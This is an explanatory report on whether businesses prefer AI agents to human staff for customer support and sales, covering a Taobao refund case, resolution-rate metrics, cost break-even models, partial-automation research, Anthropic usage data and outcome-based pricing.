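# Do businesses prefer AI agents to human staff for customer-facing work, and what does it mean for jobs?

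## What does it mean for a business to choose an AI agent over a member of staff?

Customer-facing work means dealing directly with customers and potential customers. Support staff answer questions, change orders and handle complaints. Sales staff find out which enquirers are likely to buy (known as qualifying leads), make the case for the product and close the sale. For a long time, a firm that wanted more of this work done had to hire more people or pay another company to hire them. Websites, telephone menus and simple chatbots took over some routine enquiries, but they failed when a customer asked for something their designers had not foreseen.

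Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, removed much of that limit because they can reply to almost anything a customer writes or says. Firms use them in two ways. AI assistance suggests replies, finds information or writes summaries while a person stays in charge of the conversation. An AI agent talks to the customer and carries out the task, for example by changing the order in the firm's system. Contact centres have long called their human staff "agents" too, so this report calls the people "staff" or "representatives". They may work for the firm directly or for an outsourcing provider, a company that supplies support or sales staff to other firms, often from another country.

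O*NET OnLine, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists fifteen tasks for customer service representatives. They give out information, take orders, cancel accounts, calculate charges, collect payments and keep a record of each contact. They also refund money or exchange goods, check that promised changes were made, refer complaints they cannot resolve, and offer customers other products. The work is repetitive and often unpleasant. Of the representatives who answered the database's questionnaire, 42% reported dealing with rude or angry people every day.

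The United States had about 2.67 million customer service representative jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. Employers usually ask for a high school diploma and train people on the job. The Bureau's table of *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives median pay of $44,770 a year, against $50,980 across all occupations, and total US employment of 170.3 million. About one US job in 64 is therefore a customer service representative job, and one per cent of the occupation is nearly 27,000 jobs. The count excludes people who mainly sell or provide technical support, whom the Bureau lists under other titles, and workers abroad who serve American customers.

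### One refund, handled three ways

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a chat transcript from Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer had paid 653 for an order, had been refunded only 598, and wanted to know why. Alibaba has run its support service with staff alone, with AI assistance and with an AI agent, so we can follow this request through each set-up.

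Staff who work without a language model still use other software. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe the standard tools on Taobao. A simple chatbot takes the first question and passes whatever it cannot settle to a representative. The representative has a panel beside the chat with the customer's order history and earlier contacts, and a searchable library of stock replies and procedures. The representative must do everything else, including noticing that the two sums differ, finding out why, deciding what the customer is owed, arranging the payment, explaining it, and staying polite throughout, usually while handling two or three other chats.

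AI assistance adds a box to the representative's screen. In the assistant that Alibaba tested in early 2024, the box showed two lines of text that the customer could not see, a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed next step. Representatives could send the text with one click, edit it first, or ignore it. In the refund case, the assistant might have pointed to the missing part of the payment, or it might have proposed telling the customer that the refund was complete. Either way, a person had to judge the suggestion before the customer read anything, and a person still had to see the refund through. Ni and colleagues found that representatives with access used a suggestion in about 22% of their chats, and that 18% of them never used one. In *Generative AI at Work*, the best-known earlier study of such a tool, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) also looked at a system that staff were free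 to ignore.

The refund chat took place in the third set-up. Alibaba's AI agent works out the problem from the order record and earlier chats, asks the customer questions to narrow it down, and then applies the firm's standard procedure. Here it replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue, which seems to have been correct for the refund the customer had applied for but didn't help them. After three rounds a representative took over, asked for the order number, and found a service fee that the customer had not included in the refund request. The representative refunded the fee and stayed in the chat until the customer confirmed that the money had arrived.

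An escalation is a handover from an AI agent to a person. On Taobao, one monitoring program can trigger an escalation when the customer sounds frustrated, and another can do so when the request goes beyond what the AI agent can do. Each chat the AI agent handles also has an assigned representative, who can watch it on a separate screen and step in without waiting for an alert. In a sample of 11,069 chats that the AI agent handled in August 2024, Wang and colleagues found that 44% escalated because the request was beyond the system and 9% because of the customer's mood. Staff took over another 12% on their own initiative, and nobody stepped in for the remaining 35%.

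Those remaining chats are full automation, in which the AI completes the whole task and no person works on it. The escalated chats, and all the chats in which staff used AI assistance, are partial automation, in which the AI does part of a task, or does it under supervision, and a person completes it.

An AI agent's resolution rate is the share of customer contacts it settles without human involvement. Sellers of AI agents advertise this figure more than any other, but it depends heavily on what counts as settled. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes*, the billing guide for the AI agent Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or does not ask for more help. Under that rule, the Taobao customer's conversation would have counted as resolved if the customer had given up when told that the refund was in order.

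Rates can also change when the service stays the same. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the company's rate counted only "verified" resolutions until May 2026, meaning those with additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. It now also counts "contained" ones, where the AI agent handled the request and no person got involved. If 100 conversations include 40 verified resolutions and 20 contained ones, the old formula gives 40% and the new one 60%. Zendesk has recalculated two years of past data, so a client's own dashboard stays consistent, but a rate published before the change is not comparable with one published after it.

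### A task is not a job

A high resolution rate is weaker evidence about employment than it seems, because a representative's job consists of many tasks and an AI agent may handle only some of them. Alibaba allowed its AI agent to handle only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the experiment. If the agent settled 35% of those, it reduced the staff's chats by about two in every hundred. Both percentages would be higher now, because AI agents have improved a great deal since August 2024, but the share of chats taken off staff is still one percentage multiplied by the other. The saving in hours may be smaller than the saving in chats, since the requests that go to software first tend to be the simple ones.

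The same caution applies to AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already used for. Researchers often build these measures from task lists like the one in O*NET OnLine. An occupation can score high because AI could do most of its tasks, even if the remaining tasks still require someone at a desk all day.

When AI takes work off staff, the firm has to decide what to do with the time saved. Substitution means using AI in place of staff, so that the firm buys fewer hours of human work for the same output. Augmentation means using AI to increase what each member of staff can do. AI agents are only loosely associated with substitution, and AI assistance with augmentation. For example, on Taobao, representatives who had an AI agent handling some of their chats gave more attention to the others and switched away from them less often, which is augmentation.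 If AI assistance lets ten people do the work of eleven, a firm with a fixed number of customers can employ one person fewer, which is substitution.

AI can raise or lower labour demand, the amount of human work that firms want to buy at a given wage. One way it can raise demand is by bringing in more customers. A retailer that can afford to answer questions at midnight will get more questions, and some of them will need a person. Economists use the term scale effect for the extra output and work that follow when a service becomes cheaper or better. Whether this effect is large enough to offset substitution has to be measured, and the answer may differ between support and sales.

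### How a firm ends up with fewer people

Layoffs are the most visible way to cut human work, but probably not the most common. A firm can freeze hiring and have the same staff handle a growing number of enquiries. *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, by Forrester, a research company that advises such firms, describes enquiries growing without a matching rise in headcount. A firm can also shrink its headcount through attrition, by not replacing people who leave.

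Employers can cut jobs in this occupation quickly by not replacing people who leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact centre staff leave each year. At that rate, a centre of 100 people loses five a month and could shrink by a fifth in four months without dismissing anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a lower rate of 11% of jobs a year, or about 289,500 openings, all to replace people who leave. At least part of the gap arises because the Bureau's method leaves out people who move from one contact centre to another. Even at the Bureau's rate, the occupation would be about a fifth smaller in two years if employers across the country filled none of those openings.

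When a business redeploys representatives to other posts, its support team shrinks but its total headcount does not. Outsourcing makes the change even harder to see. The software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied employed support staff both directly and through other firms, and most of those in the sample worked in the Philippines. If such a company renews a provider's contract for fewer people, its own headcount stays the same, and any job losses appear in the provider's accounts and perhaps in another country's statistics. When staff are paid per task, there may be no job loss to record. Taobao's representatives in the AI agent experiment were gig workers whose pay depended on the number of chats. Alibaba credited them for the AI agent's chats too, but a firm that did not would have cut their earnings without removing anyone.

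Gartner (2026), another research and advisory company, asked 321 heads of customer service about these routes in September and October 2025. Sixty-three per cent were letting frontline headcount fall through attrition, and 75% were moving representatives into new roles. Only 31% had laid off staff in response to AI or planned to do so by the end of March 2027.

Press reports of "AI layoffs" therefore miss most of the ways AI could reduce staffing. They can also overstate AI's role, because a firm that is short of money may prefer to describe its cuts as modernisation. In a separate release, Gartner (2026) judged that the wider economy had influenced most recent cuts in customer service, and that automation alone did not explain them.

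### Saying, buying and doing

Economists distinguish between stated preference, what people say they would choose, and revealed preference, what their actual choices show. Surveys of managers measure stated preference. Firms' purchases and staffing decisions are evidence of revealed preference, though the two kinds of decision show different things.

Far more organisations expect to cut customer service staff than have done so because of AI. In Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025), over 80% of organisations expected to reduce the number of representatives within 18 months, but only 20% of leaders had already reduced staffing because of AI. The share was 21% in a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders, which Gibson reported in November in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (2026). The forecasts could still prove right, since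 the 18 months run until spring 2027. But 91% of the leaders in the earlier survey were under pressure from their executives to adopt AI, which gives them a reason to announce ambitious plans.

The wording of the questions probably matters as well. Of the same 321 people, 63% reported letting headcount fall through attrition and 20% reported having cut staff because of AI, which is hard to reconcile. Some of the 63% may have only just begun. Others may not count an unfilled vacancy as a cut, or may not attribute it to AI.

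Purchases are better evidence of preference than plans, because they cost money. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists a charge of $0.99 for each conversation that the AI agent resolves, and a firm that keeps paying it presumably wants those conversations resolved without a person. But that preference is about tasks, and the firm may have bought the AI agent to cover nights and weekends, or to clear a backlog, while keeping all its representatives.

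Headcount comes closest to what most people mean when they ask whether businesses prefer AI to staff, but it is the hardest of these measures to interpret. In Gartner's autumn 2025 survey, 55% of leaders said staffing was stable while they handled more customers. Those firms may have wanted to keep their people, or they may have used AI in place of new hires. Telling which would require knowing how many people they would have hired without AI, which a survey of current staffing can't measure.

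## When is a finished task worth more to a firm than a faster worker?

A firm choosing between AI assistance and an AI agent can start by comparing what an average customer contact costs under each. With AI assistance, a person still handles every contact. Let h be the cost of the staff time a contact takes without AI, g the productivity gain, and t what the tool costs per contact. Staff who get through 15% more contacts an hour spend 1/1.15 of the old time on each, so:

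cost per contact with AI assistance = h/(1+g) + t

With an AI agent, the firm pays an amount a for the AI on every contact. The AI agent resolves a share s. Staff handle the rest, and each of those contacts costs a fraction d more than usual, partly because the representative has to read what has already happened. The AI agent will also get some of its resolutions wrong. If e is the share of resolutions that are wrong, and L is what each one costs the firm in repeat contacts, mistaken refunds or lost customers, then:

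cost per contact with an AI agent = a + (1−s)·h·(1+d) + s·e·L

The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose a contact costs $5 of staff time, assistance makes staff 15% faster (close to what Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured) and costs $0.10 a contact, the AI agent costs $1 a contact, and escalated contacts take 20% more work. AI assistance then costs $4.45 a contact. The cost of the AI agent depends on its resolution rate:

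| Resolution rate | AI agent, no errors | AI agent, 10% of resolutions wrong at $10 each | AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5.80 | $6.00 | $4.45 |
| 40% | $4.60 | $5.00 | $4.45 |
| 60% | $3.40 | $4.00 | $4.45 |
| 80% | $2.20 | $3.00 | $4.45 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.45 |

Without errors, the AI agent becomes the cheaper choice once it resolves about 43% of contacts. With errors, the threshold rises to about 51%. Setting the two costs equal gives the general rule:

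break-even s = [a + h(1+d) − h/(1+g) − t] / [h(1+d) − e·L]

An AI agent with a low resolution rate costs a firm more than using no AI, because the firm pays for the software and then pays staff to handle the contacts it doesn't resolve. At a 20% resolution rate, a contact costs $5.80, against $5 for staff working unaided. The AI agent needs to resolve a third of contacts to beat unaided staff. A good assistance tool raises that threshold by lowering the cost of using staff.

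The resolution rate at which an AI agent becomes cheaper than AI assistance for staff depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 35% if the firm also gives AI assistance to the staff who take escalated contacts, and to 31% if the seller charges only for resolved contacts. It rises to 78% where staff time costs $1.50 a contact because the staff work in a lower-wage country, and with the same errors as before, the AI agent is never cheaper there. Even where staff time costs $5 a contact, AI assistance is cheaper at any resolution rate if 10% of resolutions are wrong and each error costs more than about $34.

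Of these inputs, managers are probably most likely to underestimate d. An AI agent tends to settle the easy contacts, so the ones left for staff are harder than average, even before the cost of the handover. Suppose the average contact costs $5 in staff time, and the agent resolves half of all contacts, which would have cost only $2.50 each. The other half must then cost $7.50 each. The AI agent then costs $4.75 a contact, which is more than AI assistance, even though the table suggests that a 50% resolution rate is enough when there are no errors.

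### The last few contacts

In the formula, each extra percentage point on the resolution rate saves the same six cents, but staffing costs in a real support centre don't fall that evenly. A firm that promises customers a person at any hour has to cover 168 hours a week, which takes more than four full-time staff even if hardly anyone calls.

The same thing happens within a single hour. Suppose 100 six-minute calls arrive and the firm wants to answer 80% of them within 20 seconds. Erlang C, the standard staffing formula for call centres, gives 14 people. If an AI agent settles 90 of the calls, the firm needs three people, who are busy a third of the time. If it settles 98, the firm still needs one person, or 7% of the original staff, to handle the remaining 2% of calls, which take 12 minutes.

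A support team also has costs beyond staff time, such as recruiting, training, supervision and drawing up rotas. Suppose these come to $8,000 a month for a firm with 10,000 monthly contacts, or $0.80 a contact. The firm pays nearly all of this whether the AI agent resolves 60% of contacts or 99%. Going from 99% to 100% saves the $0.80 as well as the usual six cents, about 14 times as much as any earlier percentage point. So finishing the whole task may be worth far more to a firm than the last 1% of the workload suggests.

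A second argument for the value of the last few per cent is that they raise output. If AI takes over 90% of the staff time in each contact, one person can handle ten times as many contacts. At 99%, one person can handle a hundred times as many, but the total still depends on how many people the firm employs. Jones and Tonetti make this point about whole economies, where the tasks that people still do are "weak links" that limit output even after machines have taken over most of the others. The extra capacity is worth little to a support centre with a fixed number of enquiries, but a lot to a sales team with more names on its list than it can ever call. An old enquirer with an expected value of $3 isn't worth ringing at $4.45 a call, but is at $2.

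*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, gives another reason, which is that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a closely related group therefore has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of the automatable tasks to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more, because the firm can then adopt the technology fully. In customer support, a representative who no longer handles ordinary refunds may get slower at spotting what is odd about an unusual one, a problem that goes away only if the AI agent handles the unusual refunds too.

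Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion in *O-Ring Automation*, using a model in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. The name comes from Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production, in which one weak part can ruin the whole product. A refund that takes five steps, each done correctly 95% of the time, comes out right only 77% of the time. In such a model, automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so firms may automate several tasks together.

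The same model also gives firms a reason to keep people, because a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the others and does them better. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, applies this to a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. If the quality of the service depends on that 10%, better automation makes the people who do it more valuable. Gans expects this more in professional work than in clerical work, where displacement may be more direct. Customer support has some of both. Most contacts are routine, but the handling of one bad complaint may decide whether a firm keeps a customer.

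The jump in value at 100% also has practical limits. A firm can pay an outsourcing provider by the contact to take its few remaining contacts, and the provider can spread the cost of rotas and supervisors over many clients. This turns the firm's fixed cost into a variable one and removes much of the reason to automate the last few per cent. An AI agent also needs people to check its answers and update its instructions, so the firm still needs some supervision. And a firm with no support staff has nobody to answer customers when the software fails. Few firms will automate all their support soon, but they can automate a single queue or shift much earlier. If an AI agent handles the overnight messages and leaves the few it can't settle until morning, the firm can close the night shift.

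### The case for stopping at partial automation

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that a good AI system may be fairly cheap, but a nearly perfect one usually costs too much to be worthwhile. They conclude that a firm often does best to automate a task only partly, and they expect many tasks to stay partly automated in the long run.

They treat a task as a set of classification decisions, such as whether a part is faulty or which species appears in a photograph, and ask how accurate a system the firm should build. The cost has four parts: engineers, training data, the computing power for training, and the computing power for each use. The benefit is the staff time saved, which they measure with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let H_task be the uncertainty before anyone has looked, H_AI the uncertainty left after the AI has looked, and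 H_req the uncertainty left when a typical worker has finished. Then:

share of staff time saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

For example, suppose a photograph could show any of 500 species and the AI narrows the choice to five. Uncertainty falls from ln 500, about 6.2, to ln 5, about 1.6. If a worker would normally end up certain, the AI has saved about three-quarters of the worker's time. The task is fully automated once the AI's remaining uncertainty is no greater than a typical worker's, so the AI only has to match the usual human error rate. The link between uncertainty and time comes from psychology experiments, mostly on quick choices and reading. Applying it to a whole work task is an assumption, though a reasonable one for jobs like inspection.

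To estimate the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of possible answers, and fitted a curve to the results. For a task with two possible answers, the curve implies that a small system saves 80.4% of the staff time, while a medium-sized one, which uses four times as much data and a hundred times as much training computation, saves 91.1%. With 500 possible answers, the small system saves 35.1% and the medium one 75.1%. A firm with a complicated task therefore gets more for the extra money, but still ends up further from full automation than a firm with a simple one.

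They then applied the curve to 420 visual tasks in US occupations. They took the usual error rates from a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work, and wages and firm sizes from official statistics. GPT-4o estimated how many decisions and possible answers each task involved, and researchers checked the estimates. If each firm has to build its own system, AI is worth using for only 10.8% of the pay for this visual work: 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. People keep the other 89.2%, mostly because each firm has too little of the work to cover the cost of a system.

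Stackpole's *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* describes an example from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. In a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each, that check costs about $14,000 a year, far less than building and running a vision system.

The result is very different when firms share a system. Li and colleagues find that if one supplier builds the AI and every firm in the economy with the same task uses it, full automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for 95.8% of the pay for visual work. They treat this as an upper bound. But even when only firms in the same narrow industry group share a system, full or partial automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for 96.7% of that pay.

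So the conclusion that firms should stop at partial automation depends heavily on each firm paying for its own development. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* quotes Martin Fleming, a co-author of the study that reached this conclusion, telling a conference that "partial automation is pervasive" and that full automation is limited to relatively few tasks. That fits the study's result for firms that build their own systems, but it is hard to reconcile with the result for shared systems.

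### Does the result hold for a language model bought off the shelf?

Customer support looks much more like the shared case. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell language models at a price per use, but say that suppliers of AI agents for particular industries have mostly yet to appear. In customer support, Intercom and Zendesk already sell AI agents to thousands of firms. A business with five representatives can pay for an AI agent by the conversation and leave the cost of developing it to the seller, whereas the small bakery couldn't justify building a vision system.

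Some of their argument still applies when a firm buys an AI agent. The agent can write a polite reply in any major language, but it doesn't come with a particular shop's rules, such as refunding the service fee separately. Someone at the firm has to connect it to the order system, write down the rules and test the answers. Rare requests need as much of this preparation as common ones, so the cost per contact rises steeply as the firm tries to automate the last of them. Suppose that preparing the agent for one type of request costs $2,000, and each contact it then resolves saves $6 of staff time. If 1,000 customers a month make that request, the firm recovers its money in ten days. If ten do, it takes nearly three years. A firm could sensibly leave such rare requests to staff, even though it paid nothing to develop the language model itself. Better models make more requests worth automating,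 since a model that can work from the firm's existing manuals needs less preparation for each type.

The number of possible answers probably matters in customer support too. Li and colleagues find that airport security screeners, who mostly choose among a handful of categories, could hand over 24% of their working time, nearly all of it to full automation. Zoologists identifying animals from more than 250 possible species could hand over about 6%, all of it to partial automation. Telling a customer where a parcel is resembles the screeners' task, while handling a dispute over three months of charges is closer to the zoologists'.

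The two calculations treat mistakes differently. Li and colleagues count only the staff time that AI saves, assume that people will resolve whatever uncertainty the AI leaves, and leave payoffs that depend on errors to future work. Their approach suits an inspector who looks at every doubtful item, but it suits an AI agent less well, because a wrong answer can reach a customer with no person in the conversation. The e·L term accounts for that loss, and including it would make full automation less attractive than their shared-system result implies. Partial automation also works less smoothly in a live conversation than in their model. An AI that has narrowed 500 possibilities to five can pass on the short list, whereas an AI agent that gives up halfway leaves a person to deal with an annoyed customer.

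There is less direct evidence on language models. Krass describes a separate study by several of the same researchers, in which people with relevant job experience graded the work of 40 language models on text-based tasks. The work was good enough to use without edits between 47% and 73% of the time, depending on the job family. The researchers expect that rate to reach 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029. They found steady progress across many kinds of work, with few sudden jumps on particular tasks.

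Those success rates are already around or above the break-even points in the worked example, but they aren't resolution rates. Unlike the graders, a firm running an AI agent often doesn't know which answers have failed. A finished piece of text is also easier to deliver than a conversation that ends in a transfer of money. Neil Thompson, another co-author, told the same conference that "this last mile problem is a big deal".

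### Why a firm may automate steps that people do better

So far the comparison has treated a contact as one piece of work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) breaks work into a sequence of steps and shows that the best way to do one step can depend on who does the steps next to it. A person can do a step alone, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. When AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, a person checks only the last one. AI repeats the chain until every step succeeds, so the expected human time is the time for one check divided by the product of the steps' success probabilities.

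They give an example with three steps, which the Taobao refund can illustrate. Reading the customer's records takes a person 25 minutes. AI does it correctly 95% of the time, but checking its work also takes 25 minutes. Working out why the customer is short of money takes a person 6 minutes. AI gets it right only 30% of the time, and each check takes 3.5 minutes. Writing the answer takes a person 8 minutes. AI gets it right 90% of the time, and each check takes 4 minutes. If the firm assigns each step separately, it should leave the first two to a person and give only the last to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final answer, AI succeeds about one time in four, so the person makes nearly four 4-minute checks on average, or 15.6 minutes in total. The firm therefore saves time by giving AI all three steps, even though AI is clearly worse than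 a person at the middle one.

The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, AI does both with one check and the job takes about 24 minutes. Peyman Shahidi, who co-wrote the paper, compares teachers with tutors in Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*. Teachers prepare material in advance, and AI can take over much of that. Tutors go back and forth with the student, which leaves AI fewer steps in a row. Support conversations also go back and forth, which may be one reason that an AI agent that can handle the whole conversation is worth so much more than one that drafts single replies.

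Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues rate AI quality from 0 to 1. As quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.92, the firm uses AI only for the easier step, and the time falls from 14 minutes to about 10. Above 0.92, the firm uses AI for both steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1. A firm that had seen only the earlier gains could easily conclude that better AI would save little more time.

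Limited evidence suggests that firms already work this way. Demirer and colleagues combined the task lists in O*NET with data on which tasks people bring to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Comparing similar tasks in different occupations, they found that AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did the task next to it. Chains of adjacent tasks done by AI were short, averaging 1.45 tasks. O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers used a language model to infer it and checked the ordering in several ways. The results are associations and don't show that automating one task causes the next to be automated. Conversations with Claude are also a poor guide to AI agents that deal with customers.

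In their model, a person checks the end of every chain, but customer service often has no such check. When an AI agent sends its answer straight to the customer, only the customer can catch a mistake, and they may not notice that a refund is too small. The firm could have a representative approve each answer. Using the earlier figures, suppose approval takes a fifth of the usual staff time, or $1, and the representative catches every mistake, each of which then costs $6 to put right. If one resolution in ten is wrong, checking adds $1.60 to the cost of each resolution, while not checking adds a tenth of L. Approval is therefore cheaper once an uncaught mistake costs the firm more than $16. On those figures, a firm would let the AI agent answer questions about delivery times by itself but have a person approve large refunds.

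## What do firms buy, and how do they pay for it?

When firms connect Anthropic's Claude to their own software, they mostly have it do tasks rather than work on them with a person. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined a million records from August 2025 of traffic through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. It classed 77% of the records as automation and 12% as augmentation. On Claude.ai, the chat product, the split was nearly even. These figures record what firms did, so they are better evidence of preference than a survey. But Anthropic sells the API, and the way it sorted the traffic makes the figures weaker evidence about customer support.

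### What counts as automation in Anthropic's data

Claude itself sorts the records, assigning each to one of five patterns or to none. Anthropic counts two of the patterns as automation. In "directive" use, someone gives Claude a task and it completes the task with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", Claude does the task and the user gives feedback where needed. In the other three patterns, which count as augmentation, the user asks for an explanation, works on something with Claude over several rounds, or asks for comments on their own work.

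A Claude.ai record covers a whole conversation, while an API record covers only one request and its reply because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in the January edition of the index, API requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier ones. A single exchange can hardly show two parties working through several drafts, so the API figure would lean towards automation even if firms used Claude exactly as people do in the chat product.

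In customer support, this can make AI assistance look like an AI agent. When a representative clicks a button for a suggested reply, the software sends Claude the customer's message with an instruction to draft an answer. That exchange looks directive, so it probably counts as automation, even though a person reads the draft and decides whether to send it. The January edition lists analysing business emails and drafting replies as 0.28% of API traffic, but the records can't show whether anyone checked the drafts. Conversely, a customer who asks an AI agent why a bill went up may look like someone learning, which counts as augmentation, even though no member of staff took part.

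How much people delegate also depends on the product, even for the same task. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, a tool that works on a task for long stretches by itself. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. Neither product is a customer support system, but the comparison suggests that a high automation share partly reflects how firms access the model.

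The later editions don't show a steady move towards automation. In November 2025, about three-quarters of API records were still automated, while on Claude.ai augmentation was again more common than automation, at 52% to 45%. Claude judged 49% of the API tasks successful, against 67% on Claude.ai, where users can clarify and try again. The automated share of API traffic then fell sharply in February 2026, according to the March edition (Anthropic, 2026). By then, Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API sample, and it splits coding work into many small requests, so the fall may have little to do with customer service.

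Customer service tasks, such as automated help with payments and billing, are common in the API traffic. Sales outreach is growing faster from a small base. Its share at least doubled between November and February, and personalised cold emails to businesses were 0.47% of API traffic in November. This work includes researching which businesses might buy, adding to customer records and drafting cold emails. These are early steps in a sale, and a person may still do the selling.

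In a separate labour-market study, Anthropic ranked customer service representatives second among all occupations for "observed exposure", its measure of how much of a job Claude already does at work. They scored 70.1%, according to the table as reproduced by The Decoder, a technology news site. The measure gives automated use full weight and augmentation half, so it has the same coding problem. A tool that drafts replies for staff to check could count as if it had replaced them.

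The cost of the model probably has little effect on whether firms use AI agents. Appel and colleagues compared similar tasks and found that those costing 1% more were used only 0.29% less. Customer service requests are also among the cheapest, because the replies are short. Replies to complaints and to questions about a shop's goods were about 40% of the average length. Most firms that want an AI agent pay much more than the cost of the model, because they buy a finished product from a company that has built it on a model like Claude.

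### From a fee per seat to a fee per result

Sellers of support software have usually charged by the seat, meaning a monthly fee for each employee who logs in. Under this arrangement, an AI agent that lets a client employ fewer representatives also reduces the seller's income. Suppose a client with 100 representatives pays $100 a seat, or $10,000 a month. If the seller's AI agent lets the client manage with 60 representatives, the fee falls to $6,000. Sellers therefore have a reason to stop charging by the seat, whatever their clients want.

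*The AI pricing and monetization playbook*, a guide from Bessemer Venture Partners, which invests in software companies, lists three ways to charge for AI: for use, for each completed task, or for each successful outcome. In customer support, the outcome is usually a resolved conversation. Zendesk began charging for automated resolutions in August 2024, according to Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%*. In November 2026 it added Unlimited, a plan with no seat fees. The client sets a budget and spends it on outcomes, including back-office tasks at $0.15 each. The plan is in early access, and Zendesk still sells its seat-based plans.

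| Product | List price | What the client pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin | $0.99 | A conversation the AI agent resolves |
| Zendesk, bought in advance | $1.50 | A conversation the AI agent resolves |
| Zendesk, pay as you go | $2.00 | A conversation the AI agent resolves |
| Zendesk Unlimited | from $0.99 | A resolved issue, whoever resolves it |

The last row differs from the others because, under Unlimited, Zendesk charges for an issue resolved "by AI, a human, or both". If a representative settles the problem, the client pays both the representative and Zendesk, so automating saves the client more. Suppose staff time costs $5 a contact and the fee for a resolution is $1.50. If the client pays the fee only when AI resolves the issue, handing the contact to an AI agent saves $3.50. Under Unlimited the client owes the fee either way, so it saves the full $5. If staff time costs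 only $1.50, as it might in a lower-wage country, the AI agent saves nothing under the first arrangement but $1.50 under Unlimited. A contract that charges the same for human and AI work can therefore give a firm the strongest incentive to replace people.

OpenAI has also begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task such as a support conversation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, is starting to do the same. But most sellers of AI products don't charge this way. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18% six months earlier.

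### Who pays when the AI agent fails?

Payment by result protects the client less than it seems to. For example, if an AI agent resolves 40 of 100 contacts at $0.99 each, the client pays $39.60. At the same fee for every conversation, the client would pay $99, so the seller gives up about $59 because of the 60 failures. But the client still has to pay staff to handle those 60 contacts, and if each takes $1 of extra work after the handover, the failures cost the client another $60. If four of the 40 resolutions are wrong and each costs $10 in repeat contacts and lost customers, the client also loses $40, and it has paid about $4 in fees for the wrong answers.

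The seller also usually decides what counts as a result. Zendesk, Salesforce and the marketing software company HubSpot each define a billable outcome differently (Velasco, 2026, *Pricing por resultado en IA*). Intercom accepts a customer's silence as a resolution. Zendesk is stricter, counting an automated resolution only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation confirms that the agent dealt with the problem. It doesn't charge for escalations or for conversations that fail this test.

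Even the stricter test has gaps. If the AI agent wrongly tells a customer to expect a refund, the customer may not complain within the 72 hours, because a refund can take a week to reach a bank account. A customer who gives up and buys elsewhere doesn't reopen the conversation either. Zendesk also uses its own AI to check the conversations it will bill for. A client that wants an independent check has to read a sample of the resolved conversations itself, or match them against later complaints and repeat contacts.

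The definition of a resolution can also differ between the bill and the dashboard. Zendesk's reported resolution rate now includes unverified "contained" conversations, but Tutova reports that the company charges only for verified resolutions. The billed number is probably the better guide to how well an AI agent works, since the client has a reason to dispute it.

### How high are the resolution rates that sellers report?

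Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, told Tutova that AI agents resolve between 80% and 90% of support interactions at the company's most advanced customers. Zendesk says in its announcement of the new plan that clients can automate "up to 84%" of service requests. Both figures describe the best cases and come from a company that sells AI agents.

Typical results are much lower. New Bearings, a website that tracks changes in occupations, cites a 2026 Zendesk report in which the median firm kept 41.2% of its simplest enquiries away from staff, and the top quarter 58.7%. The share of all enquiries would be lower, since these figures cover only the easy ones. New Bearings is a second-hand source and not always reliable. For instance, it gives Anthropic's exposure figure for customer service representatives as 34.3%, less than half the figure in the table The Decoder reproduced.

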